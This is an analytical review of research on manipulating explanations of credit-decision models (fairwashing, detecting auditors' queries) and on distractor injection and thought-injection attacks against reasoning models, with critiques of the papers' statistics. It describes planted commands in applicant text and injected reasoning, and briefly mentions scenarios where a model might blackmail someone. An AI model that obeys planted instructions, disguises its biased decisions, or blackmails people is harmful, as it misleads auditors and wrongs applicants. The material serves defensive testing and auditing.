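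Anders and colleagues also retrained image networks so that the heat maps showed the number 42, which changed accuracy by only about 0.2%. Applying the projection made the maps of the original and manipulated networks look alike again. An owner who knew about the projection could train against it, but with much less success. To use the projection, the auditor first has to find out which changes are realistic. In the credit example, the tax rule determines this. For CIFAR-10's small images, the estimate took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and Anders and colleagues describe larger images as a computationally demanding and unsolved challenge.

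### Explaining a more respectable model

A bank can also give a misleading explanation without changing its model. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) gave that name to creating a false impression that a model respects ethical values. In their version, the owner trains a simple second model that mostly agrees with the real one but is fairer, and presents it as the explanation.

The substitute is a rule list, a short series of if-then rules that the reader applies in order until one fits. Their program, LaundryML, looks for lists that minimise

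(1 − β) · disagreement + β · unfairness + λK

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the rule list and the real model decide differently, and unfairness is the difference between two groups' approval rates. K is the number of rules in the list, and β sets how much fairness counts. The program produces many such lists, and the owner picks a convenient one. To explain a single refusal, the owner needs only a list that also refuses that applicant.

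A substitute can hide much of the gap in approval rates between men and women and still have high fidelity, the share of decisions on which it agrees with the real model. Suppose the bank approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A substitute that refuses 25 of the approved men, approves 25 more women and otherwise copies the bank halves the gap to 10 points and still has a fidelity of 95%.

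*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) reports similar results on real data. The researchers used logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) as the substitute and more than halved the measured unfairness on four datasets, for several kinds of model and four definitions of fairness. Fidelity stayed above 96% for a bank's marketing calls, 92% for census incomes, 90% for credit card defaults and 81% for COMPAS. The credit card result is the least impressive because the original gaps were at most 4 points, compared with approval-rate gaps of 24 to 28 points on COMPAS. An auditor could not have used the low fidelity on COMPAS as evidence of fraud, because substitutes built without any fairness requirement did not agree with the models much better.

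Aïvodji and colleagues found that the substitute's fidelity was about the same for people whom the owner had not used to build it, so an auditor might not catch the owner by testing it on new people. Its fidelity was also similar when they compared it with other models trained for the same task, so a routine update of the bank's model would not necessarily expose the substitute.

An owner can sometimes mislead people by choosing which true explanation to give. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that could tell an applicant she would have got the loan if she belonged to another group, but instead tells her she would have got it with twice the income. Both statements may be true of the model. A test of accuracy would pass the second one, even though it leaves out the discrimination.

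### Querying with realistic applicants

If the detector works because LIME and SHAP generate implausible people, an auditor can query the model with plausible ones. Baniecki and Biecek list this kind of focused sampling as a defence. In the calculation above, if the detector recognised only 10% of the queries, the apparent effect would be 0.72 for race and 0.05 for the day of the week.

The auditor needs good data to generate realistic applicants, and the bank usually knows its applicants better than the auditor does. Realistic queries also cannot separate features that always occur together. If everyone of one race lived in one postcode, realistic applicants would not show whether the model uses race or postcode. SHAP may then split the credit between them, so each feature's score understates the discrimination. Realistic sampling does not help when the bank runs the explanation method itself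 and applies it to a substitute model.

An auditor can also look for the detector. If the model refuses a real applicant but approves several near copies that differ only in trivial details, the system may be switching between models. A single model with irregular decisions can produce such jumps too, so they justify a closer look but do not prove fraud.

### Comparing decisions on real cases

Under Slack and colleagues' attack, the model still discriminates against real applicants, and an auditor can measure this without any explanation, most simply as the gap in approval rates between groups. The auditor has to choose the cases, or take all of them from the decision log, because the owner could hand over a selected sample of records that hides the bias, an attack Aïvodji and colleagues mention.

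A gap in approval rates does not show what caused it. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants from one group would repay and 40 of 100 from another, and the bank approves exactly those people. The approval gap is 20 points, but among people who would repay, the approval rate is 100% in both groups. When repayment rates differ, a bank cannot satisfy all the common fairness measures at once, and it can defend itself with whichever one suits it. It is also unknown whether the people the bank refused would have repaid.

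Equal approval rates for men and women are weak evidence too, because a bank could keep them equal by refusing creditworthy women and approving the same number of women who will default. Comparing applicants with similar finances would reveal this if the auditor knows which financial details matter. None of these comparisons shows why the bank refused a particular applicant.

### Examining the model itself

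With the weights and code, an auditor can look for a detector, change a single feature in real applications, and confirm that the model reproduces the decisions in the bank's log. This last check can rule out a substitute that makes different decisions from the real model, but a model with a detector would pass because every case in the log is real. A detector may also be hard to find if the owner has trained one network to do the work of all the parts.

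Direct access to a model does not make attributions trustworthy, because the methods that Heo and Anders fooled already use the model's weights. For the credit model with taxes, changing gender on a real application is a better test, because the model's output shifts by 1.8 regardless of the gradient. But this test misses a model that doesn't take gender or race as an input and instead uses a substitute such as occupation or postcode. To detect such substitutes, the auditor has to decide which features stand in for race and whether the bank has a legitimate reason to use them.

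### Can explanations alone show that a model is fair?

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, claim that methods that explain a finished model can never prove that it judges different groups by the same criteria. They call these methods "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness" and believe that better algorithms will not remove this limit.

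They define explanations as fair if, among people who are alike in every relevant feature, the explanations follow the same distribution for every group. They claim that for any explanation method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, some fair model and some unfair model receive identical explanations. In their proof sketch, they construct a model that matches the unfair one on real cases and the fair one on the auditor's queries. This is in effect Slack and colleagues' attack with a detector that perfectly distinguishes real cases from the auditor's queries.

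The construction works only if the auditor's queries and the real cases do not overlap. If an auditor queries the model with a real application, the model would have to give both the fair and the unfair answer to the same input. The limit therefore comes from the owner being able to recognise the queries, whereas Popoola and Sheppard attribute it to input-output access alone.

The definition is also a problem because it judges a model by its explanations. If both models give every person the same explanation, they either both satisfy the definition or both violate it, so the proof does not produce one fair model and one unfair model. We can repair the argument by calling a model unfair when it uses race, whatever its explanations show. The conclusion is then correct but narrower. When an owner can recognise the queries, explanations based on them cannot establish that the model ignores race.

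According to Popoola and Sheppard, Anders and colleagues proved that no method of this kind can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones. The theorem covers only the gradient and two related methods, all of which use the model's weights, and it assumes that real data vary in far fewer directions than there are input features. It supports the suspicion that attributions are easy to forge, but doesn't prove this for every method.

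They also argue that nobody can observe the same person with two different races. This matters for indirect discrimination, because a person of another race might also have had another postcode or job. It matters less for direct discrimination, because an auditor can submit the same application twice with only the race changed. If she does this for 300 randomly chosen real applications and no decision changes, she can be 95% confident that race alone would change the decision for fewer than about 1% of applicants (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This works only if the bank cannot recognise the altered copies, and she would still have to test separately for discrimination by postcode.

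## Planting an unrelated task in a reasoning model's prompt

A loan applicant might add a logic puzzle to the bank's form, along with text telling the model to solve it and then approve the loan. An extractive rationale model could leave the puzzle out of its rationale, but a reasoning model reads the whole form and can work on any part of it in its reasoning trace.

If the puzzle changes the decision, the model may have been distracted and lost track of the application while working on the puzzle, or it may have followed the planted instruction. Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a model should treat only as material to work on. A bank that blames distraction might filter out puzzles and still approve the loan of anyone who plants a plain command.

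### Irrelevant sentences without an instruction

Early tests planted no instructions, so they measured only distraction. For *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 school maths problems that the language models of the time could solve and made many versions of each by adding an irrelevant sentence. One problem asks how much a woman spends on soap in a year if an $8 bar lasts two months. The correct answer is $48, but after the researchers added a sentence about a neighbour who buys shampoo every ten months, the model answered $96, $960 or $192, depending on the style of prompt.

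When prompted to reason step by step, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the versions with an added sentence. The researchers tested 4,000 of these versions, about 40 per problem, and the model solved every version of only 6% of the problems. For a bank, the 72.4% corresponds to an applicant who adds one remark at random, and the 6% to an applicant who can try about 40 remarks and needs only one to work. The 6% would probably have been higher with fewer versions per problem, so such figures are comparable only between tests that use the same number.

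The model solved 63.1% of the altered problems when the added sentence was on the problem's topic, and 80.7% when it was not. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its overall accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. Taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1%, but even then the model solved every version of only 30% of the problems.

Those models are long obsolete, but newer ones have the same weakness. *DAGGER* (2026) found that irrelevant details in Bengali maths problems lowered reasoning models' accuracy by 14.2 to 19.9 percentage points. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that training on strong distractors made models more accurate, including on problems unlike those in the training.

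### Remarks that fit any maths problem

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for irrelevant text that would mislead a reasoning model on any problem. Their method, CatAttack, uses one language model to propose additions and another to judge the answers. To save money, they ran the search on DeepSeek V3, which answers without a long reasoning trace. They started with 1,618 problems that V3 could solve and allowed up to 20 attempts on each. V3 answered 574 of them incorrectly once text was added, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 also answered 114 of these altered problems incorrectly.

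The researchers then read the altered problems that had fooled R1 and found that only about 60% still meant the same as the originals; the added text had changed the question in the rest. A tester who skips this check will count correct answers to the changed questions as errors.

Rajeev and colleagues took three pieces of text from the successful attacks that could be added to any problem: advice about saving money, a fact about how much cats sleep, and a question suggesting a particular wrong answer. The question is a misleading hint, so it is not strictly a distractor. In the paper's first version, from March 2025, R1's error rate on 225 problems rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, which they describe as a threefold increase.

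That comparison exaggerates the effect of the added texts. The 4.5% counts a problem if any of the three texts led to an error, so the model had three chances to fail. If it fails on 1.5% of single runs, and the failures are independent, it would fail at least once in three runs on 1 − 0.985³ ≈ 4.4% of the unaltered problems. The real figure is probably lower, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, but the baseline should have had three runs too. When each text is counted separately, the suggested answer doubled R1's error rate and the fact about cats left it unchanged. According to the abstract, however, the fact about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

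The added text also made some responses longer. With the text included, 28% of R1's responses were more than 1.5 times as long as without it, and 16.2% were more than twice as long. Some of the extra length may be ordinary variation between runs, but an applicant could still raise the bank's computing costs without changing any decision.

### A puzzle with a command attached

*Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* combines irrelevant material with a command. The attack is black-box, and the adversary cannot see the system prompt either (the standing instructions in which the operator sets the main task). The researchers built each attack in three steps:

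1. Choose a puzzle from one of five kinds: competition maths, programming, logic grids, completing a sequence of brackets, or simple arithmetic.
2. Attach an instruction that gives the puzzle priority and tells the model how to respond to the main task.
3. Insert both at the start, middle or end of the user's message.

The attack succeeds when the model completes the main task without the planted text but fails to complete it with the planted text. The researchers chose planted tasks that conflict with the main task, so that no model could satisfy both.

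The researchers tested six models on five benchmarks. MMLU-Redux has multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and MATH-500 has maths problems. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, BFCL V3 tests whether it calls software tools correctly, and JudgeLM tests whether it can pick the better of two answers. For comparison, they also planted commands without a puzzle, in four common styles, and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU-Redux.

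| Model | No attack | Command with a puzzle (range over five kinds) | Command without a puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.0 | 84.9 to 89.9 | 88.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | all below 1 | below 1 |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 63.2 | 17.1 to 58.8 | 50.4 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 80.3 | 7.9 to 23.1 | 15.3 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84.0 | below 1 to 12.8 | 1.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 74.9 | 2.8 to 15.1 | 13.1 |

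Claude lost 14.1 points at worst, with a logic puzzle, while R1 got almost every question wrong with every kind of puzzle. A high score without an attack therefore did not indicate robustness. Larger models were not necessarily more robust either, since Qwen-3-4B did better under attack here than Qwen-3-8B, which has twice as many parameters. But on both IFEval and BFCL V3, Qwen-3-8B scored higher with three of the five kinds of puzzle, so the researchers overstate their results when they call the smaller model consistently more robust.

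### What the distraction rates count

The researchers also asked a language model to judge whether each response was distracted, and they report separate rates for reasoning traces and final answers. A trace or answer counts as distracted if it follows the planted command or includes any work on the puzzle, unless it identifies the planted text as a distraction. For R1 on MMLU-Redux with arithmetic puzzles, 99.7% of reasoning traces and 100% of final answers were distracted. The reasoning and the final answer can also differ in whether they show the model following the planted task.

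Distracted responses can still be correct. When Claude solved maths problems with a bracket puzzle in the prompt, the judge classified 63.3% of its reasoning traces and 49.5% of its answers as distracted. Claude often worked on both tasks and got the maths right, and its accuracy was 94.8%, compared with 98.0% without the attack.

Accuracy also fell in a case where the judge found almost no distraction. With a competition maths puzzle in the prompt, Claude's accuracy on MMLU-Redux dropped by 10.8 points, although the judge found fewer than 0.3% of its traces or answers distracted. The researchers acknowledge exceptions to the link between distraction and accuracy, but they don't explain this one. A tester would learn more by counting separately how often the model works on the puzzle, obeys the command, and gets the main task wrong.

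### Position and further training

The planted text lowered accuracy most at the end of the prompt, by 60.4% on average, compared with 52.5% in the middle and 48.7% at the start. The bracket puzzle was the exception, with slightly more effect in the middle. The "up to 60%" in the paper's abstract is therefore close to the end-of-prompt average, not a maximum, and R1 lost far more than that on MMLU-Redux. If the bank's software puts the applicant's text last in the prompt, a tester should put the attack there too.

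The researchers also examined reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check. They compared OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, with and without this training, and concluded that the training improved accuracy on clean prompts but made the model easier to distract.

The printed results don't support the claim that the training makes the model more vulnerable to attack, because the better scores under attack appear in the column labelled as the trained version. The column headings may be swapped. If so, the training lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 9.66% to 0.68% when an arithmetic puzzle was planted in the prompt, and barely changed it without an attack (49.33% against 49.60%). These results aren't a sound basis for choosing a training method until the researchers confirm which column is which, and even then they cover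 only one pair of small models.

### Training a model to ignore planted tasks

To help models resist planted tasks, the researchers fine-tuned four of the open models on prompts that contained them. Supervised fine-tuning trained each model to imitate about 5,100 responses that stuck to the main task. Preference training used about 1,500 pairs of responses to teach the model to prefer a correct response to a distracted or incorrect one. Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. Preference training had almost no effect alone, but sometimes helped a little more when added after supervised fine-tuning.

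The gains were large for the Qwen models. With both kinds of training, Qwen-3-8B's average accuracy under attack rose from 4.5% to 57.8% on MMLU-Redux and from 5.8% to 57.3% on JudgeLM. Its MMLU-Redux score was still about 24 points lower than without an attack. The improvement on IFEval was smaller, from 37.1% to 46.8%.

DeepSeek-Llama-8B gained much less, and on JudgeLM it did slightly worse after the training. The paper reports a gain of 39.9 points on IFEval, but this is an arithmetic error. The 56.6% it lists as the average is the sum of the three scores, 16.5%, 18.1% and 22.0%. The correct average is 18.9%, so the gain was about 2 points.

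The defence reduced accuracy on clean prompts only slightly. Qwen-3-8B lost about 2 points on MMLU-Redux, BFCL V3 and JudgeLM. For some models, the added computing time was a bigger drawback. Phi-4-reasoning-mini used about five times as many tokens per clean MMLU-Redux question (10,819, up from 2,183), while its accuracy rose by only 0.6 points.

The training prompts used the same kinds of puzzle and the same positions as the attacks, so the results don't show whether a model would ignore a new kind of planted task. The tests of the defence also covered only competition maths, programming and logic puzzles planted in the middle of the prompt, although attacks generally did more damage at the end. A bank that adopts this defence should test it with planted tasks that the training did not include.

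### Distraction or obedience?

The researchers say their attack differs from ordinary prompt injection because it takes over the model's reasoning instead of just giving it an order, but their own comparison makes this hard to accept as a general explanation. In 19 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, commands without a puzzle did at least as much damage as one or more kinds of puzzle. This was true of all six models on MMLU-Redux.

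R1's near-zero scores on MMLU-Redux seem to reflect obedience to the planted command more than confusion. The command was to choose option E, but MMLU questions normally have only four options, A to D. A model that lost track of the question and guessed among those four would still be right about 25% of the time. R1 scored below 1%, as expected if it nearly always followed the command. With the plain command, it also wrote less than usual, averaging 542 tokens instead of 941, so long digressions in its reasoning cannot explain those errors.

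The puzzle's difficulty made little consistent difference. Simple arithmetic could do as much damage as competition maths, and the researchers take this as evidence that extra reasoning is harmful in itself. A simpler explanation is that the model is obeying the planted command, which is present whether the puzzle is easy or hard.

The other benchmarks give the distraction account more support. These are the percentages of correct responses for Qwen-3-4B, with the five kinds of puzzle averaged:

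| Benchmark | No attack | Command without a puzzle | Command with a puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 80.3 | 15.3 | 14.8 |
| MATH-500 | 93.4 | 6.0 | 24.8 |
| IFEval | 83.0 | 49.0 | 37.0 |
| BFCL V3 | 56.4 | 56.6 | 43.4 |

Adding a puzzle made the command less effective on maths. On BFCL V3, the command alone had no effect, but adding a puzzle lowered the score by 13 points. The puzzle might have distracted the model, but the planted text also asks the model to solve it, and a model that does so instead of calling the right tool is following that request.

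Some of the losses on IFEval may also be due to the limit on response length. With a programming puzzle in the prompt, DeepSeek-Llama-8B produced an average of 28,718 tokens per response, close to the limit of 32,768, so many of its responses were probably cut off before the model had finished. A bank could reduce these failures by raising the limit, but that would not stop a model from obeying an applicant's instructions.

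Obeying the planted text may also not always be a fault in this test, because the text sits in the user's message and developers train models to follow users' instructions. In the bank's case, the model should not follow the applicant's instructions, since he is not the user, but it can distinguish his text only if the prompt makes clear which text is his.

### The missing control

To separate the two explanations, a tester needs four versions of every input: the original alone, with a puzzle, with a command, and with both. The version with only a puzzle must not ask the model to solve it or to change its answer. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* does not include such a version.

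Suppose a bank's model decides 90% of past applications correctly. Its accuracy falls to 88% when only a puzzle is added to the prompt, 50% when only a command is added, and 45% when both are. These are losses of 2, 40 and 45 points, so adding both lowers accuracy by 3 points more than the two separate losses combined (45 − 2 − 40 = 3). Nearly all of the loss comes from the model obeying the command. If accuracy were instead 60% with only the puzzle and 88% with only the command, distraction by the puzzle would be the main problem.

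This calculation fails when the command alone brings accuracy close to zero, as it did for R1, because a puzzle can't lower accuracy much further. The tester should then use a weaker command. Counting the errors that match the planted command separately from other errors also helps. For instance, if the command asks for an approval, wrongly refused applications can't result from obeying it.

A fifth version would ask the model to solve the puzzle and then decide the application correctly, to test whether a second task hurts performance when it doesn't conflict with the first. Gupta, Liu and Zou ran a test of this kind on five open models, including Qwen-3-4B and Qwen-3-8B, in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026). While answering a question, the models had to keep three words in mind, count keywords or do arithmetic. Average accuracy fell by at most 6.5 points, and on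 maths problems the extra arithmetic lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points. In the injection study, by contrast, an arithmetic puzzle with a planted command lowered Qwen-3-4B's maths accuracy from 93.4% to 21.0%.

The planted command is the most likely cause of the difference in damage between the two studies, because the difference is so large and arithmetic was easy in both. However, the studies used different problems and prompts, and an average over five models can hide a bad result for one of them. The second tasks in Gupta and colleagues' test were also much easier than a competition maths problem.

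Irrelevant text can sharply reduce a model's accuracy even when it contains no command. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added random documents, unrelated chat histories or misleading text written to resemble the question. The accuracy of one model they tested, a later version of R1, fell from 81.6% to between 76.3% and 76.7% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On competition maths, it fell from 76.0% to about 70% with random documents or chats, and to 41.4% with text that resembled the question. As in the 2023 school maths test, the material closest to the problem was the most distracting.

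The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, is larger than the typical drop. It was measured on a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using a harmonic mean over 11 datasets, which gives low scores a lot of weight. One of the model's tool-use scores fell from 10.2% to 0.8%, and that alone pulled the mean down sharply. With an ordinary average, the model's overall score would have fallen by about 45%.

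None of these studies tested a model released in 2026, and the six models in the injection study all date from the first half of 2025, so their percentages are weak evidence about a system that a bank might buy now. A developer's system card, the safety report published with a model, may give a success rate for prompt injection. If that rate counts only how often the model obeyed planted commands, it doesn't measure how often an irrelevant puzzle led the model to a wrong decision without any command. To learn that, the bank would have to run the four versions on its own model.

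## Inserting misleading thoughts into a model's own reasoning

A puzzle in the bank's form is part of the model's input, but misleading text can also appear in the reasoning trace, among sentences the model wrote itself. A language model chooses each word based on all the text so far, including any text in its trace that it didn't write. If the trace contains "The applicant is asking for 1,500 euros" when the real request is for 15,000, the model may assess the smaller loan.

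Researchers use thought injection to test whether a model can recover from misleading reasoning. They write part of the reasoning trace themselves and let the model continue. A model that recovers gets as many answers right as it would have without the inserted text. One large study found that models usually fail to recover, while another found that they nearly always do. Both studies tested several of the same models, so the results must differ mainly because of how the researchers ran the tests.

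### How foreign text gets into a trace

Some reasoning models search the web or run code while they reason, then reason from the results. Sohee Yang and colleagues point out in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* that a web page could carry a harmful thought into the reasoning trace this way. A loan applicant can't write in the trace directly, but one with a business website could put text there for the bank's model to find. A harmful thought can also enter by accident, when one model starts an analysis, makes a mistake and passes its work to another.

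Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) found in *I Think, Therefore I Attack* that text in a document could affect an open model as if it were the model's own reasoning. This text led the model to take unauthorised actions in up to half of the runs, while ordinary planted instructions never worked.

Some systems expose their reasoning so that a person can correct it. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tests a robot-control model that writes out its reasoning before it moves. Swapping one thing for another in the reasoning lowered the robot's success rate by 20.8 percentage points, even though its instruction was correct. When the instruction was wrong, inserting correct reasoning recovered 47.8 points of the lost success. The same access to the reasoning that lets a supervisor correct the robot would therefore let someone else mislead it.

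### Starting the trace with an unhelpful thought

Sohee Yang and colleagues used 2,064 questions from mathematics, science and programming, and four kinds of unhelpful thought:

- An uninformative thought is rambling that contains nothing about the question, such as "Let me break this down step by step". Many of these thoughts end by announcing that the answer has been found.
- An irrelevant thought is a model's reasoning about a completely different question.
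- A misdirecting thought answers a slightly altered question. For example, the real question asks for p(8), where p is a polynomial of degree 5, and the thought works out p(6) for a polynomial of degree 3.
- An incorrect thought tackles the right question but reaches a wrong answer. The researchers collected these from a small model that makes many mistakes, and found one for 1,240 of the questions.

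The tests also included irrelevant and misdirecting thoughts cut to 10%, 33% or 66% of their original length. Most of the tests used five R1-Distill models, which are smaller open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

The researchers first showed the models each thought and asked whether it was helpful, then placed the same thoughts at the start of the models' reasoning traces. Without any inserted thought, every model averaged more than 70% correct.

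| Inserted thought | Recognised as unhelpful when the model is asked | Damage at the start of the trace | Gain from adding "But wait, let me think again" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Best of the four kinds | Smaller | 2 to 13 points |
| Irrelevant, 10% of its length | Nearly always, by the larger models | Severe, and worse in larger models | 2 to 13 points |
| Irrelevant, full length | Somewhat less often | Severe at every model size | 2 to 13 points |
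| Misdirecting, 10% of its length | Usually | Smaller | 2 to 13 points |
| Misdirecting, full length | Less often | Severe | 15 to 34 points |
| Incorrect | Poorly | Severe | 15 to 34 points |

In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy, which would take a model from 80% to about 6%. Failing to recover from an incorrect thought is understandable, because the model has to check the working to find the mistake. It is more surprising that models failed to recover from irrelevant thoughts, since the larger models recognised nearly all of them when asked.

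Larger models also did worse than smaller ones when short irrelevant thoughts were inserted into their reasoning. The smallest R1-Distill model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, although it was the weaker model without the inserted text. The same pattern appeared in two other model families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, but it faded as the irrelevant thoughts got longer.

The researchers read 60 of the 70-billion-parameter model's responses to short irrelevant thoughts, 30 failures and 30 successes. In 28 of the failures, the model continued with the irrelevant topic. In 16 of the successes, it wrote in the trace that it was working on the wrong question. In another nine, it returned to the right question only in its final response, so the trace did not show how it reached the answer. The other five successes were correct by chance.

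Telling the models in advance to look for mistakes in their thinking changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" right after the inserted thought worked better, as the table shows. Even with this addition, the models reached at most about half their normal accuracy after an incorrect or full-length misdirecting thought.

### Disturbing a trace that was correct

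Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, object that the earlier test resembles an attack through the prompt, because the model wrote none of the reasoning in the trace. They took correct traces from nine open models and altered each one about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. They then deleted everything after the change and let the model that had written the trace continue.

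Of the seven kinds of change, paraphrasing rewrote the whole trace up to that point, and the other six changed or added a single step. The table shows how much the length of the trace changed, excluding the inserted text. It gives the average and median of the figures that von Recum and colleagues report for each model.

| Change to the trace | Average change in length | Median change in length |
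|---|---|---|
| Correct next step written by another model | +50% | +6% |
| Paraphrase of the reasoning so far | +28% | −37% |
| Random characters scattered through a step | +86% | +18% |
| Unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia | +229% | +158% |
| Wrong next step | +58% | +16% |
| False mathematical fact | +64% | +20% |
| Opening of a thought on another topic | +96% | +35% |

The researchers used 600 mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had solved. Each problem produced 7 × 5 = 35 altered traces per model, and the model continued each trace eight times, for a total of about 2.9 million continuations across all models.

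The models recovered almost perfectly in most cases. Larger models generally did better, and early changes did more damage than late ones. In another test on the logic problems, the researchers inserted five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B still answered 99.1% of the problems correctly. The accuracy of the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 63.4% after one wrong step to 45.6% after five.

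For most models, recovering from a wrong step added little to the length of the trace, but the Wikipedia text more than doubled it. The averages are much higher than the medians mainly because of one model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Its traces grew by about 400% even when the inserted step was correct, so correcting errors can't explain all of the extra length. A bank should measure the extra length on its own model.

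Von Recum and colleagues report that paraphrasing shortened traces by about 60% for most models, but their figures show a reduction of that size for only three of the nine. Traces shortened by less for four others, and grew by 238% and 331% for the remaining two.

### One problem and the 5-of-8 rule

One of the mathematics problems asks for a two-digit number. Putting a 5 in front of it produces a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. If the number is N,

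500 + N = 9N − 12

so 8N = 512 and N = 64. As a check, 9 × 64 − 12 = 564.

The researchers inserted, 30% of the way through the trace, the false claim that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number formed by putting a 5 in front of it. A model that relied on this would write 9N = 500 + N − 10 and get N = 61.25, which isn't a whole number. In the published continuation, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B rejected the claim and went back to the condition in the problem.

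Suppose the model continues this trace eight times and gives the correct answer, 64, in six of them. It passes the main test, which requires at least five correct answers, and the weakest, which requires at least one. It fails the strictest, which requires all eight.

The 5-of-8 rule keeps a single wrong continuation from counting as a failure, but it also hides occasional errors. If each continuation independently has an 80% chance of being correct, the model passes 94% of the time, and at 90% it passes 99.5% of the time. A model with a near-perfect score could therefore still be wrong in one run out of ten, and a bank would normally run its model only once per application.

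Results for single runs are also available for one kind of change, a wrong step in a logic problem. After that change, eight of the nine models gave the correct answer in 94% to 99.8% of runs. Those models recovered well, but a tester should report the single-run figure for every kind of change.

### Why the two studies disagree

The most likely explanation is that a model usually begins its trace by restating the question, so even the earliest changes left part of that restatement in place. After the researchers inserted a passage about slavery into the model's reasoning on the two-digit problem, the model wrote that its own problem was about a two-digit number and returned to it. But when the whole trace so far is about something else, the question appears only in the prompt.

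The amount of inserted text also differed between the studies. Sohee Yang and colleagues inserted up to an entire train of thought, often including a final answer, while von Recum and colleagues inserted one sentence to start the model on another topic.

One of their own results looks much more like the earlier study's. On the logic problems, when the change came after 10% of the trace, adding "Wait" after the opening of an unrelated thought raised the share of problems passing the 5-of-8 test by an average of 20.5 points across the models. The share can't exceed 100%, so without "Wait" it was at most 79.5%, far from near-perfect. When the change came after 90% of the trace, "Wait" added only 6.7 points. Unrelated thoughts were also especially disruptive for EXAONE-Deep-32B, which belongs to one of the families in which larger models had done worse in the earlier study.

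Whether another model wrote the reasoning seems to matter less than where the reasoning appeared in the trace. Von Recum and colleagues also had models continue each other's altered traces. QwQ-32B passed the 5-of-8 test on 97.1% of problems when the 1.5-billion-parameter model had begun the trace, and on 99.3% when QwQ had begun it. The small model passed on only 67.1% of problems when it continued QwQ's traces.

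*Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a model can be less affected by text from other sources than by its own. It examines scenarios in which a model might blackmail somebody or report wrongdoing. Sentences written by people or other models had almost no effect on the decision when inserted into the model's reasoning, and the model often ignored them. Replacing a sentence with another that the same model had generated at that point had much larger effects. Tests that insert errors from other sources may therefore underestimate the harm that a model's own mistakes would do.

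The later study was also an easier test for the models because it used only problems that all nine, including the smallest, had solved. Most were probably easy for the larger models. The earlier study included questions that the models often got wrong without any interference. A bank would have a similarly easy sample if it tested only applications that even a weak model decides correctly, leaving out the borderline cases.

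The tester should also continue each unaltered trace eight times, since a weak model may have solved some problems by luck.

### Doubt as a means of recovery

Von Recum and colleagues used a language model to find sentences that questioned the preceding reasoning, such as "Wait, that's not right". These made up 15.3% of sentences in unaltered traces. The share rose immediately after most changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. It was slightly higher in traces that ended with a correct answer.

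Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It removed many expressions of doubt, leaving them in 6.8% of sentences, and the model continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of its sentences. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, although it was meant to preserve the content. The researchers conclude that expressions of doubt are central to recovery.

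The evidence supports a more modest claim. A judge model classified 7% of the paraphrased mathematics traces and 8% of the logic traces as not equivalent to the originals, so missing content may explain part of the loss. On the logic problems, adding "Wait" after a paraphrase raised accuracy by 3.0 points at the 10% mark and 0.2 at the 90% mark. The gain might have been larger if missing doubt explained the whole loss, though there may have been little accuracy to recover.

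There is better evidence that "Wait" helps models correct mistakes in their own output. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models corrected an error when it came from a user but missed the identical error in their own text. The failure rate averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models, and adding "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%, to about 7%. Some reasoning models write the word without being prompted to. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), it was the most common first word from QwQ-32B, opening 38% to 77% of its continuations, depending on the problem set.

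But a model can express doubt without recovering. In 29 of the 30 failures that Sohee Yang and colleagues read, the model stopped to reconsider at least once but only checked its work on the wrong question. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked for a haiku about a quark and the researchers injected the concept "antibiotic". The model falsely wrote that the user had corrected the topic to antibiotics, and it produced a haiku about antibiotics. In another case, the model wrote "Wait, something is off" but still kept the injected topic.

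Counting the word "wait" is therefore a poor test of recovery compared with checking whether the trace returns to the facts of the application, such as the 15,000 euros the applicant actually requested.

### Which errors do the most damage

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models school maths problems with partial solutions and asked them to finish. They compared five kinds of disturbance to those partial solutions. This was not thought injection in the strict sense, because they altered the solution they supplied rather than a hidden trace. The setup resembles a bank passing one model's unfinished analysis to another.

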